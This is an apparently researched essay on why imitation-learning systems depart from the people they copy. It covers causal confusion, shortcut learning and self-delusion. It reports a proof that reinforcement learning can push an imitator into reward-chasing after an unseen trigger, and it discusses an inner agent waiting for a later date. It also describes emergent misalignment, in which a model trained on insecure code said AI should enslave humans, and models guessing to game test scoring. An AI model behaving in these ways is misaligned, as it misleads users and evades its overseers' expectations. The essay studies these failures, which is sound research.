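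A deviation can also be systematic without serving any purpose. The cloned Mario repeatedly got stuck against obstacles because of a gap in the demonstrations. The device with the reversed steering moves further from the line in the same direction at every step, but it has no goal of doing so. Steady drift away from the demonstrator is therefore not evidence of an inner agent. Such drift can do serious damage in a vehicle or a chemical plant, but it seems unlikely to produce the long series of coordinated choices that Christiano thought a hidden transmitter would require.

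Compounding error therefore gives little support to the view that imitators acquire aims of their own. It is a bigger problem for the view that they keep the human's character, because that view depends on the imitator staying close to the human over long tasks. Foster and colleagues remove much of this worry for discrete actions, but only to the extent that the imitator can represent the person it copies.

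The most worrying imitators in the earlier arguments depend on changes that these guarantees exclude. Krueger's shop manager never had the chance to buy a wholesaler in any recorded year. If such chances remain as rare in use as they were in the demonstrations, the imitator's reaction to them adds little to its average shortfall. But the guarantee no longer applies if the market changes and wholesalers come up for sale every month. Nor would it apply, even at the first step, to an inner agent that waited for a date later than any in its training files.

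In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) deal separately with the shift that the imitator causes and the shift that comes from changes in the environment. To limit the first, they train the imitator to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions would change with small changes in the state. This training doesn't address changes in the environment, so they add a controller that estimates and counteracts them while the system is running. Their example is a drone flying through an uncertain environment, whose designers can specify in advance roughly how far conditions might depart from normal. Nobody can yet set such a limit for the situations that a general-purpose imitator of people might face.

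## What training data settle about situations they do not contain

When the first yen claims arrive from Osaka, the firm's imitator has been trained only on a year of the clerk's decisions about claims in pounds. One rule that fits all those decisions is to convert the amount into pounds and then decide as usual. Another is to refuse any meal that costs more than 100, whatever the currency. Both rules get the same log loss on the training data, and no number of further claims in pounds would separate them. But the second rule would refuse a ¥900 bowl of noodles, which the first would approve because it costs only a few pounds.

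This limit is general. *Learning When to Stop* points out that even infinite data from an old environment can't determine what the demonstrator would do in a new one if the situations met there never occurred in the old one. Copying the familiar claims more accurately doesn't reduce this problem. It can affect the imitator's first decision, whereas compounding error takes several steps to build up.

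The imitator still has to do something about the noodles, and what it does depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. With a suitable bias, limited data can settle a great deal. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radial chirp, a wave pattern whose ripples change their spacing with distance from the centre. Recovering the exact rule behind the pattern was enough to answer 56.3% of the questions about distant points from the training data alone. Groups of ordinary neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions.

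Nobody can specify exactly how a person makes decisions, so developers who train systems to imitate people depend on whatever biases their learning methods have. Researchers have found several of these biases, and each leads to a different kind of departure from human behaviour.

### A human rule with a switch in it

In Krueger's argument from simplicity, the learner adopts one short rule. An ideal predictor with the Solomonoff prior instead averages over every program that fits the data so far, giving shorter ones more weight. Cohen and colleagues proved that such an imitator always assigns some probability to behaviour that its demonstrator would never show.

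Suppose the firm later retrains its imitator with reinforcement learning, using staff ratings of the claims desk as the reward. The highest ratings go to a desk that approves everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the clerk's decisions well.
2. Choose an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a claim in yen, and call it E.
3. Write a second program that makes the same predictions as the first until E happens, and afterwards predicts whatever actions earn the highest ratings.
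4. The second program is longer, because it has to describe E, the reward and how much reward to aim for, and to include some fixed code for finding the best actions. If this takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about a millionth.
5. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No data can change the ratio of their weights, whether the firm has a year of files or a thousand years.
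6. Every program in the mixture has a partner of this kind. When the first yen claim arrives, at least a millionth of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that switch to chasing ratings.

The imitator must then give any series of actions at least a millionth of the probability that a pure ratings-chaser would give it. This limits the divergence between them:

KL(ratings-chaser || imitator) ≤ 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats.

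The limit covers everything the ratings-chaser does from then on, whether it rules on ten more claims or ten million. It can cover so many rulings because the imitator keeps learning from what it sees. After a few absurd approvals, the programs that predicted the clerk have lost most of their weight and the programs with a switch have gained it, so the imitator assigns a higher probability to further absurd approvals. Once the ratings-chaser has changed the pattern, continuing it uses up almost none of the limit.

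An imitator that only acts on its own predictions isn't in much danger from this particular switch, since the proof guarantees the switch a probability of only about one in a million. Other simple rules also have small probabilities, so the total chance of leaving the clerk's behaviour is higher, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is large. The danger comes from reinforcement learning, because an optimiser that may diverge from the imitator by 14 nats in total can take the one-in-a-million switch every time. Copying the imitator exactly uses none of those 14 nats, so the optimiser can behave like the clerk until something new happens and then diverge by the full limit.

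More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Once yen claims are routine, E has to be something else, which may take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed to describe the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Round numbers show roughly why. There is always another one ahead, and "the billionth claim" is hardly longer than "the thousandth claim".

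A different measure of closeness wouldn't help. Under *total variation distance*, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, an optimiser makes only the highest-reward actions more likely, even if the imitator perfectly copies a trustworthy person. KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the KL limit and propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure.

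The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration. Part of the extra length depends on the second program's target reward combined with how well the imitator predicted the past, and Cohen and colleagues admit that this part is hard to interpret. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so the theorem matters in practice only if real networks can also easily produce simple, inhuman behaviour.

### A teacher who says nothing

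Cohen and colleagues tested this with the base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model released in late 2023. The base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a second system wrote the teacher's. The researchers trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive student replies, which a separate program scored from 0 to 1. The teacher started from the base model's predictions and had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because its teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

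The best strategy the teachers found was to say nothing. Students tend to stay silent when the teacher does, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early in the conversation to establish mutual silence, which then took almost none to maintain. It also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to, with some success.

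A policy that always does what the base model does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from it by about 10 nats, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained AI teacher was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them, because the base model made simple, unlikely behaviour more probable than it is among real teachers.

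Doubling the length of the conversations to 512 tokens, with the same total budget, left the 10-nat teacher silent about as often as before and made the 20-nat teacher silent more often. The longer conversations halved the allowance per token, so a developer who checked only the average divergence per token would have thought the model had become safer. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

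The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can use a small budget to move an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there. In the theorem, the highest-scoring behaviour is simple because a simple program can find the best actions. The experiment doesn't confirm that part, because silence would be easy to describe whatever the reward was. The teacher also went silent within the first few replies of an ordinary conversation, rather than after an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

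### Falling back on an average answer

Real networks often give similar answers to different unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and reviews by new users. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' answers moved closer to the single answer that would have scored best in training if the network had to give the same answer to every input.

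With log loss, that answer is the overall frequencies in the data. If the clerk approved 90% of all claims, an imitator given an unreadable scan would tend to approve the claim with a probability of about 0.9, whereas the clerk would presumably have asked for another copy.

Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through a network. After training, each layer responds mainly to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces other patterns, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input, and these bring it close to the best constant answer.

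Whether this is safe depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues tested systems that could either sort a picture into one of ten categories or decline to answer. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −4 and declining 0. They trained one network to predict the score of each option. Any given category is right for one picture in ten, so choosing it without looking at the picture scores (1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5 on average, worse than the 0 for declining. As the pictures became noisier, the network's predictions moved towards these averages and the system declined more often. A second network learned only to name the right category, much as a behaviour-cloned imitator learns to name the demonstrator's action. Declining was never the right answer in its training data, so it almost never declined, however noisy the picture.

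One exception is images that someone has deliberately altered to fool a network, which push its answers further from the constant. Another involves a network that Kang and colleagues trained to guess people's ages from photographs. Its guesses rose when they scattered random specks over the faces, and they suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They don't know in general which unfamiliar inputs lead to the constant answer, and they left imitation learning to future work.

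A network's output can also keep rising or falling outside its training data instead of levelling off. Many networks are built from straight-line pieces, and Rocha and colleagues explain that such a network extends its last piece indefinitely beyond the edge of its data. If it learned x² from examples between −1 and 4, it would continue from 16 at a slope of about 8. At x = 10 it would give roughly 64 instead of 100, and the gap would keep widening. Networks built from smooth curves diverged too. Rocha and colleagues also review earlier work which found that networks of straight-line pieces can become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

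These findings probably describe different kinds of unfamiliarity. Kang and colleagues studied images and text, where an input can be unfamiliar even though its numbers stay within the usual range, and their proofs assume inputs of limited size. Rocha and colleagues considered inputs much larger than any in training. A garbled receipt might therefore get the average answer, while a claim for £5 million, fed in as a number, might get an extreme one, regardless of what the clerk would do in either case.

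### Following the wrong cue

The network that mistook specks for wrinkles applied a cue that had worked in training to a case where the cue was no longer informative, which is different from averaging or extrapolating. Imitators are especially prone to this mistake because a demonstrator's actions leave traces, which an imitator can confuse with the reasons for those actions.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is shown the road and the dashboard, the other only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light. It does well on the recordings but drives badly, because there is no longer a human driver whose braking turns on the light. The second network drives better despite having less information,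 because it has to use the pedestrians in the road to predict braking. The first network's mistake, treating an effect of an action as its cause, is called *causal confusion*.

The mistake can have little effect on the training score. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in the first frame of each stop and in the first frame after the stop ends. It makes 20 errors in all and agrees with the driver 98% of the time. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes. If something did make it brake, it would never release the pedal.

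De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the imitator's input. All the imitators predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator better but played worse. An earlier driving experiment by other researchers shows the same pattern. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

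Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention a paper that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the problem to the shift caused by the imitator's own actions. The two explanations are hard to separate in the braking example. The network relied on the light, but this did harm only because its own failure to brake kept the light off. Guo and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved under either explanation. They list driving systems that learned that a stationary car stays stationary, and others that learned to repeat their last action.

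They also prove that more data can't fix one version of the problem. To improve a robot without retraining it, they added a small network that learns from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. The network has to output the difference between the operator's action and the robot's planned action. If the network receives the planned action as input, its best solution is to predict the operator's whole action and subtract the planned one, which is far too hard for a small network with little data. Without that input, it has to learn a correction instead. With this change and two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53.3%.

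### Robots that ignore their instructions

In the braking example, 20 frames in the data counted against the wrong rule, but some datasets contain none. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. "Follow the instruction" and "do whatever goes with this camera position" fit these data equally well. When the researchers gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C.

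Three robot systems trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many laboratories, made a similar mistake. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they instead picked up a can of Coke, a task found only in another laboratory's recordings.

Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection is divided. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few settings, and the settings hardly overlap, so the background reveals the laboratory and the laboratory reveals the task. For two laboratories with nothing in common, they measure the link between relevant and irrelevant features as

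4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the two laboratories' data, in bits. The measure runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. If each laboratory uses a single object position and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each uses eight positions and eight viewpoints, all equally often, each of the four sets contributes 3 bits. C is then 12 and the link falls to 0.25. Sharing some positions or viewpoints between laboratories weakens it further, but more recordings of the same kind don't.

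The formula gives the strength of the link but not which feature the robot will follow. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn the feature that varies most between the sets. In Open X-Embodiment, the pictures vary more between the sets than the wording of the instructions does, so the robot follows the pictures.

Tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, suggest that such shortcuts are common. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested systems that succeeded more than 90% of the time and found that their performance nearly collapsed when the objects were moved or the task was slightly changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, for example to the camera angle or the arm's starting position. Changing the instructions had little effect, and further tests showed that the systems tended to ignore them completely. According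 to *RageVLA* (2026), most systems on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard still score zero on almost every test with moved objects or changed tasks, and the best averages 0.11.

Newer systems do better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, including 91.2% when the instructions change, but only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the objects move. Guo and colleagues report 99.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they gave better prompts but did not retrain. A model that has learned from a large part of human writing evidently doesn't need robot demonstrations to learn that an instruction matters more than a camera angle. Broad training makes many situations familiar that would be new to a narrow imitator.

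### What could rule out the wrong cue

Recorded actions can't distinguish between rules that fit them all equally well, so the remedies add another kind of information. De Haan and colleagues get it by experiment. If an imitator sees ten features, any subset of them might be the causes of the demonstrator's actions, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. They train one network that can base its actions on any of these subsets. They then either ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where those actions differ most, or try the subsets out and see which earns the most reward. Asking the demonstrator took far fewer questions than DAgger, because the answers were needed only to choose between candidates that had already been trained.

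When nobody can answer questions, the recordings may contain clues that imitators usually discard. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human was looking, which show that the driver was watching the pedestrian and not the light. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order of the recordings. In its example, people demonstrate a task at tables whose colour changes slightly from time to time, and an ordinary imitator fails at a table of a very different colour. Majumdar trains the imitator to use only features in which a detector finds no change over the recording period. Table colour does change, so the imitator learns to ignore it. This works only for features that varied at least a little in the recordings. If the table was always white, the imitator could still learn to rely on its colour.

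The real cause may also be missing from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake light this way, with a hazard that the imitator can't see causing both the braking and the light. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers doctors who judge how ill a patient is, and an imitator that sees only the test results. If another hospital calibrates its equipment differently, the same results indicate a different degree of illness. Bo and Ghassami show that behaviour cloning is then wrong in a consistent direction, however many patients the imitator learns from.

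Their alternative aims for the action the doctor would choose most often if someone set the visible facts and left the hidden ones to vary as they do among patients generally. It performed better than behaviour cloning on partly simulated hospital data. But it requires the doctor to decide in the same way in the new hospital. It also does not aim to match the doctor's choice for each patient, since the imitator can't see everything the doctor sees.

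Two theorems suggest that a system must learn causes to perform well when situations change. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a system can predict a demonstrator correctly after someone changes the situation from outside only if it has correctly identified which features cause the demonstrator's actions. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that keeps making nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

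Their proof shows how to recover the model from the system's choices. If we gradually replace one set of conditions with another, the exact mixture at which the system changes its decision reveals how likely it takes some outcome to be. Enough such tests reveal the whole causal structure. The main version of the theorem covers decisions that don't alter the environment, so it doesn't apply directly to a long task like driving. The theorem is also about succeeding at a task, not resembling a person, so an imitator could understand perfectly how expense fraud works and still misjudge what the clerk would do about it.

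Observation alone doesn't generally reveal what causes what, so an imitator trained only on recordings of behaviour without commentary may never learn the causal model it needs. Language models have an advantage because people write down explanations, experiments and their reasons for acting. A model that learns to predict this text learns about causes that no recording of drivers braking would reveal.

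### From narrow examples to a broad character

An imitator can also infer too much about the person it copies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with programs that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. When asked about things unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions, while the original GPT-4o practically never did.

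The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people". They don't determine which rule the model learns, because they contain no questions about ruling the world, where the two rules would lead to different answers. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the code without becoming malicious elsewhere. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the wider change, which also depended on what the code implied about its writer.

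*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters gave some.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* examines why a model becomes bad in general instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. The researchers produced the narrow solution by penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects. But the general solution fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the model's parameters, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back to being bad in general.

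A likely reason is that the model already had a representation of malicious people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on bad advice made this pattern more active. Suppressing it made the model behave better, and strengthening it in a normal model made that model behave worse. Strengthening an existing pattern is a smaller change than learning a new rule to give bad advice only about medicine.

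This is the clearest case so far of imitation on harmless-looking subjects producing hostile behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't require an inner agent, a reward or a long chain of errors. GPT-4o had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, but Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for it.

It is less clear that the model departed from its demonstrator. Someone who secretly sabotaged 6,000 strangers' programs might well hold unpleasant views on other subjects, and a model that infers this could be right about the person. Another language model wrote most of the flawed code, so there is no human author whose views on ruling the world could be compared with the model's. The expense clerk would allow a proper test. If the clerk is lenient on Friday afternoons and scrupulous the rest of the time, and an imitator trained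 only on the Friday files is dishonest about everything, then the imitator has departed from the clerk's behaviour.

The same bias can also help the firm. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a model that had gone bad, even when the examples came from a different subject. If networks learn a general character more easily than a list of separate habits, an imitator trained on thousands of ordinary, honest decisions may also be honest in cases that none of its files cover. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on something like this being true. The bias also makes the choice of examples more important, because a small set of bad ones can affect behaviour far beyond their own subject.

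## What happens when the imitator lacks the human's knowledge or skill

The expense clerk sometimes phones a manager to ask whether a business trip took place. The files don't record the call, so the imitator learns from the clerk's decision without the information behind it. Unlike the problem with the yen claims from Osaka, this one affects claims of the kind that the files contain.

Suppose that half of all trips are genuine, and that the clerk approves every claim from a genuine trip and rejects every claim from an invented one. From the files, an imitator can correctly predict that the first claim from a trip has a 50% chance of approval and that every later claim from that trip gets the same decision. If it acts on these predictions, it decides the first claim at random and repeats that decision for the rest of the trip. It pays for half of the invented trips in full and refuses to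 pay for half of the genuine ones. Nobody could detect these errors from the files, because the imitator approves and rejects whole trips as often as the clerk did.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Christiano considered this difference in Arbital's *Against mimicry* and thought it wasn't too serious, because the imitator would predict what the human would do given the information the imitator has. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that this works while the human is acting, but can fail once the imitator acts on its predictions.

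In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it has no advance information about where the prize is.

1. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2.
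2. The expert opens box 1. Since the expert is always right, the model becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it is correct.
3. Now the model has to choose. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
4. It then updates as it did when the expert chose box 1, and becomes certain that it will find the prize. The true probability is still 1/2.

The calculation in step 2 is

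(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 and box 2, respectively. A random chooser opens box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so both numbers should be 1/2 in step 4, which makes the answer 1/2 as well.

Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. The expert never makes it, and the model already predicts the expert perfectly, so more training on the same records would not remove it. It also differs from the causal confusion of the network that braked when it saw the brake light, because here the expert's choice is good evidence of where the prize is, although the imitator's own choice is not.

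The remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as *interventions*, which can have effects but reveal nothing about what came before them. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. We can infer something about the season if we notice that the sprinkler has been running for a long time, but not if we turn it on ourselves. Turning it on can still show us how slippery it makes the pavement. Similarly, the imitator should learn about the boxes from what it finds inside, not from having chosen one.

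Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator's model includes these probabilities but doesn't specify which arm is best.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But if the imitator treats its own pull like one of the expert's, the pull itself multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. The net effect is to double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it.

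In three runs of 20 pulls each, the imitator that learned from its own choices settled on the wrong arm in two of them. In one run it pulled the same bad arm 19 times, although it won only five times in all. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried several arms and was pulling the best one almost every time by the end of each run.

The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything the expert's choice depended on, and it is small if the imitator can almost work out the missing information from what it does see. The firm could solve it by recording the outcome of each phone call in the file.

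Where that isn't possible, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the imitator act during training while an expert who has the missing information shows what they would have done at each step. This resembles DAgger but is meant to prevent self-delusion, which remains even if the imitator predicts the expert perfectly. DAgger becomes less useful as those predictions improve.

In 2021, Ortega and colleagues wrote that teaching an imitator to avoid self-delusion using only recordings was an open problem. If the imitator chooses box 2 where the recorded expert chose box 1, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to a recording in which the expert chose box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 in that recording.

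Language models can make the same error, because each word they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. If developers add such conversations to the training data, the next model will learn the mistake as if someone had known it to be true.

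### Confident answers from people who knew

Language models often make false statements that sound plausible and confident, which researchers call *hallucinations*. The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains them as another result of imitating people who had knowledge the model lacks.

A person who knows a fact usually states it without checking. An imitator that lacks the fact still learns to state something, and to ask questions only as often as the person did. The essay shows that the imitator in effect guesses the missing fact, then acts as confidently as if it had observed it. The output doesn't reveal the guess, so developers who forget to supply information get no warning.

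An imitator can also know more than the person, in which case it may look up things it already knows because the person would have needed to. Similarly, if the person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, an imitator that is bad at arithmetic will also rarely use one.

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied this explanation to fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Suppose one example is a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model has already learned the title, the example trains it to give answers it has learned, but if the film was absent from its earlier training, the example trains it to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. Correct examples can therefore teach a model to make things up, and the people who write them usually can't tell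 which facts are new to the model.

Schulman thought imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when, because that depends on what the model itself knows. He suggested using reinforcement learning to teach it when. According to the essay, rewards can indeed correct overconfidence, but a poorly chosen reward can introduce other faults.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

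In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects a model. They first asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, thousands of factual questions, many times each. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and as highly known if its top answer was right every time. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of these facts.

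The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping training early, before it had learned many of them, avoided most of the harm. When training continued until the model had memorised every example, a copy trained only on unknown facts answered 55.8% of new questions about highly known facts correctly, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained only on highly known facts. Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned.

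This result fits Schulman's prediction, but any other process in which learning new facts damages knowledge of old ones would also produce it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides more direct evidence for copying. When fine-tuned models were asked questions beyond their knowledge, their wrong answers tended to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" could therefore lead a model to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions.

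Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the copying explanation against a rival. If fine-tuning simply teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows, training on any unknown fact should do about the same harm. They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names.

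Learning a million invented places with name-like labels reduced the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. Codes reduced it by no more than four points at any scale, although the model had learned them equally well. In a further test with 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points with full invented names, 7.2 when one piece of each name was replaced with a piece of code, 3.8 when two pieces were replaced, and 2.1 with codes alone.

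Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer about Milan towards Greece. They added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers close to those of an earlier version of itself. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

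These results are strong evidence against copying as the reason models forget things they used to know. They are weaker evidence about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning. Schulman's explanation is mostly about questions the model could never answer. A model could forget the Milan answer through interference and still have learned to make up answers about the Han Solo film by imitating people who had seen it.

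### Errors from prediction and from grading

Models can start making false statements before any fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate about people who were not in that data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why text prediction leads to such errors even if everything in the training data is true. For example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

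Suppose the training text contains many true statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The writers of those statements knew the dates, but the model's best prediction under log loss is to give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. When the model writes such a sentence itself, it picks a day from this distribution and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

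Their general theorem relates writing to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Take an equal mixture of true statements and randomly chosen errors, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − V/E − δ.

V/E, the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible errors, is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*, which here means giving likely statements as much total probability as they have in real text. Log loss pushes δ towards zero, so a model that can't recognise false birthdays will also write them.

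A model could avoid these errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and otherwise saying "I don't know". But it would then predict human writing poorly, because people who mention a birthday usually give the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

For pure imitation, this derivation and the copying explanation describe the same thing. The writer knew a fact, and the imitator reproduces the form of the writer's statement without knowing the fact. *Innovation* (2026) clarifies the connection by examining an earlier version of the theory, in which a "fact" is any statement the source documents could contain, true or not. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia doesn't say. The theory therefore measures departure from the demonstrators, and it shows that an imitator can fit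 its training data very well and still say things no demonstrator would have said.

Kalai and colleagues give a different explanation for why the problem survives later training. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward guessing, even if the human demonstrators never guessed.

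One proposed remedy for bluffing is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For example, a correct answer might earn one point, a wrong one lose nine, and "I don't know" score zero. A model that is 95% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is −1 and it should decline. This would help with questions people can grade, but the published experiments don't show how much of a finished chatbot's bluffing comes from grading and how much from imitation.

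### Starting a repair it cannot finish

Some errors come from a lack of skill, even when the model has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got the right answer.

Christiano's *Against mimicry* examines what imitation means when the imitator can't do what the human does. In its example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

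We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does this. A robot that always stacks slowly therefore never matches the person's behaviour, while one that always knocks the blocks over matches it 5% of the time. KL(robot || human) is infinite for the first robot and ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, for the second. A distinguisher could also identify the slow robot every time. By all these measures, the robot best imitates a competent person by always knocking the blocks over.

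Behaviour cloning scores each step instead of the finished job, so it can train a robot to start work it can't finish. Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's brakes in ten steps, and a robot learns from recordings of the work. The robot has the dexterity for the first seven steps, which include removing the old brakes, but not for fitting the new ones. If it declines the job, it matches none of the mechanic's steps. If it carries out the first seven, it matches 70% of them. Training therefore favours removing the old brakes, although the customer would be much safer if the robot declined the job.

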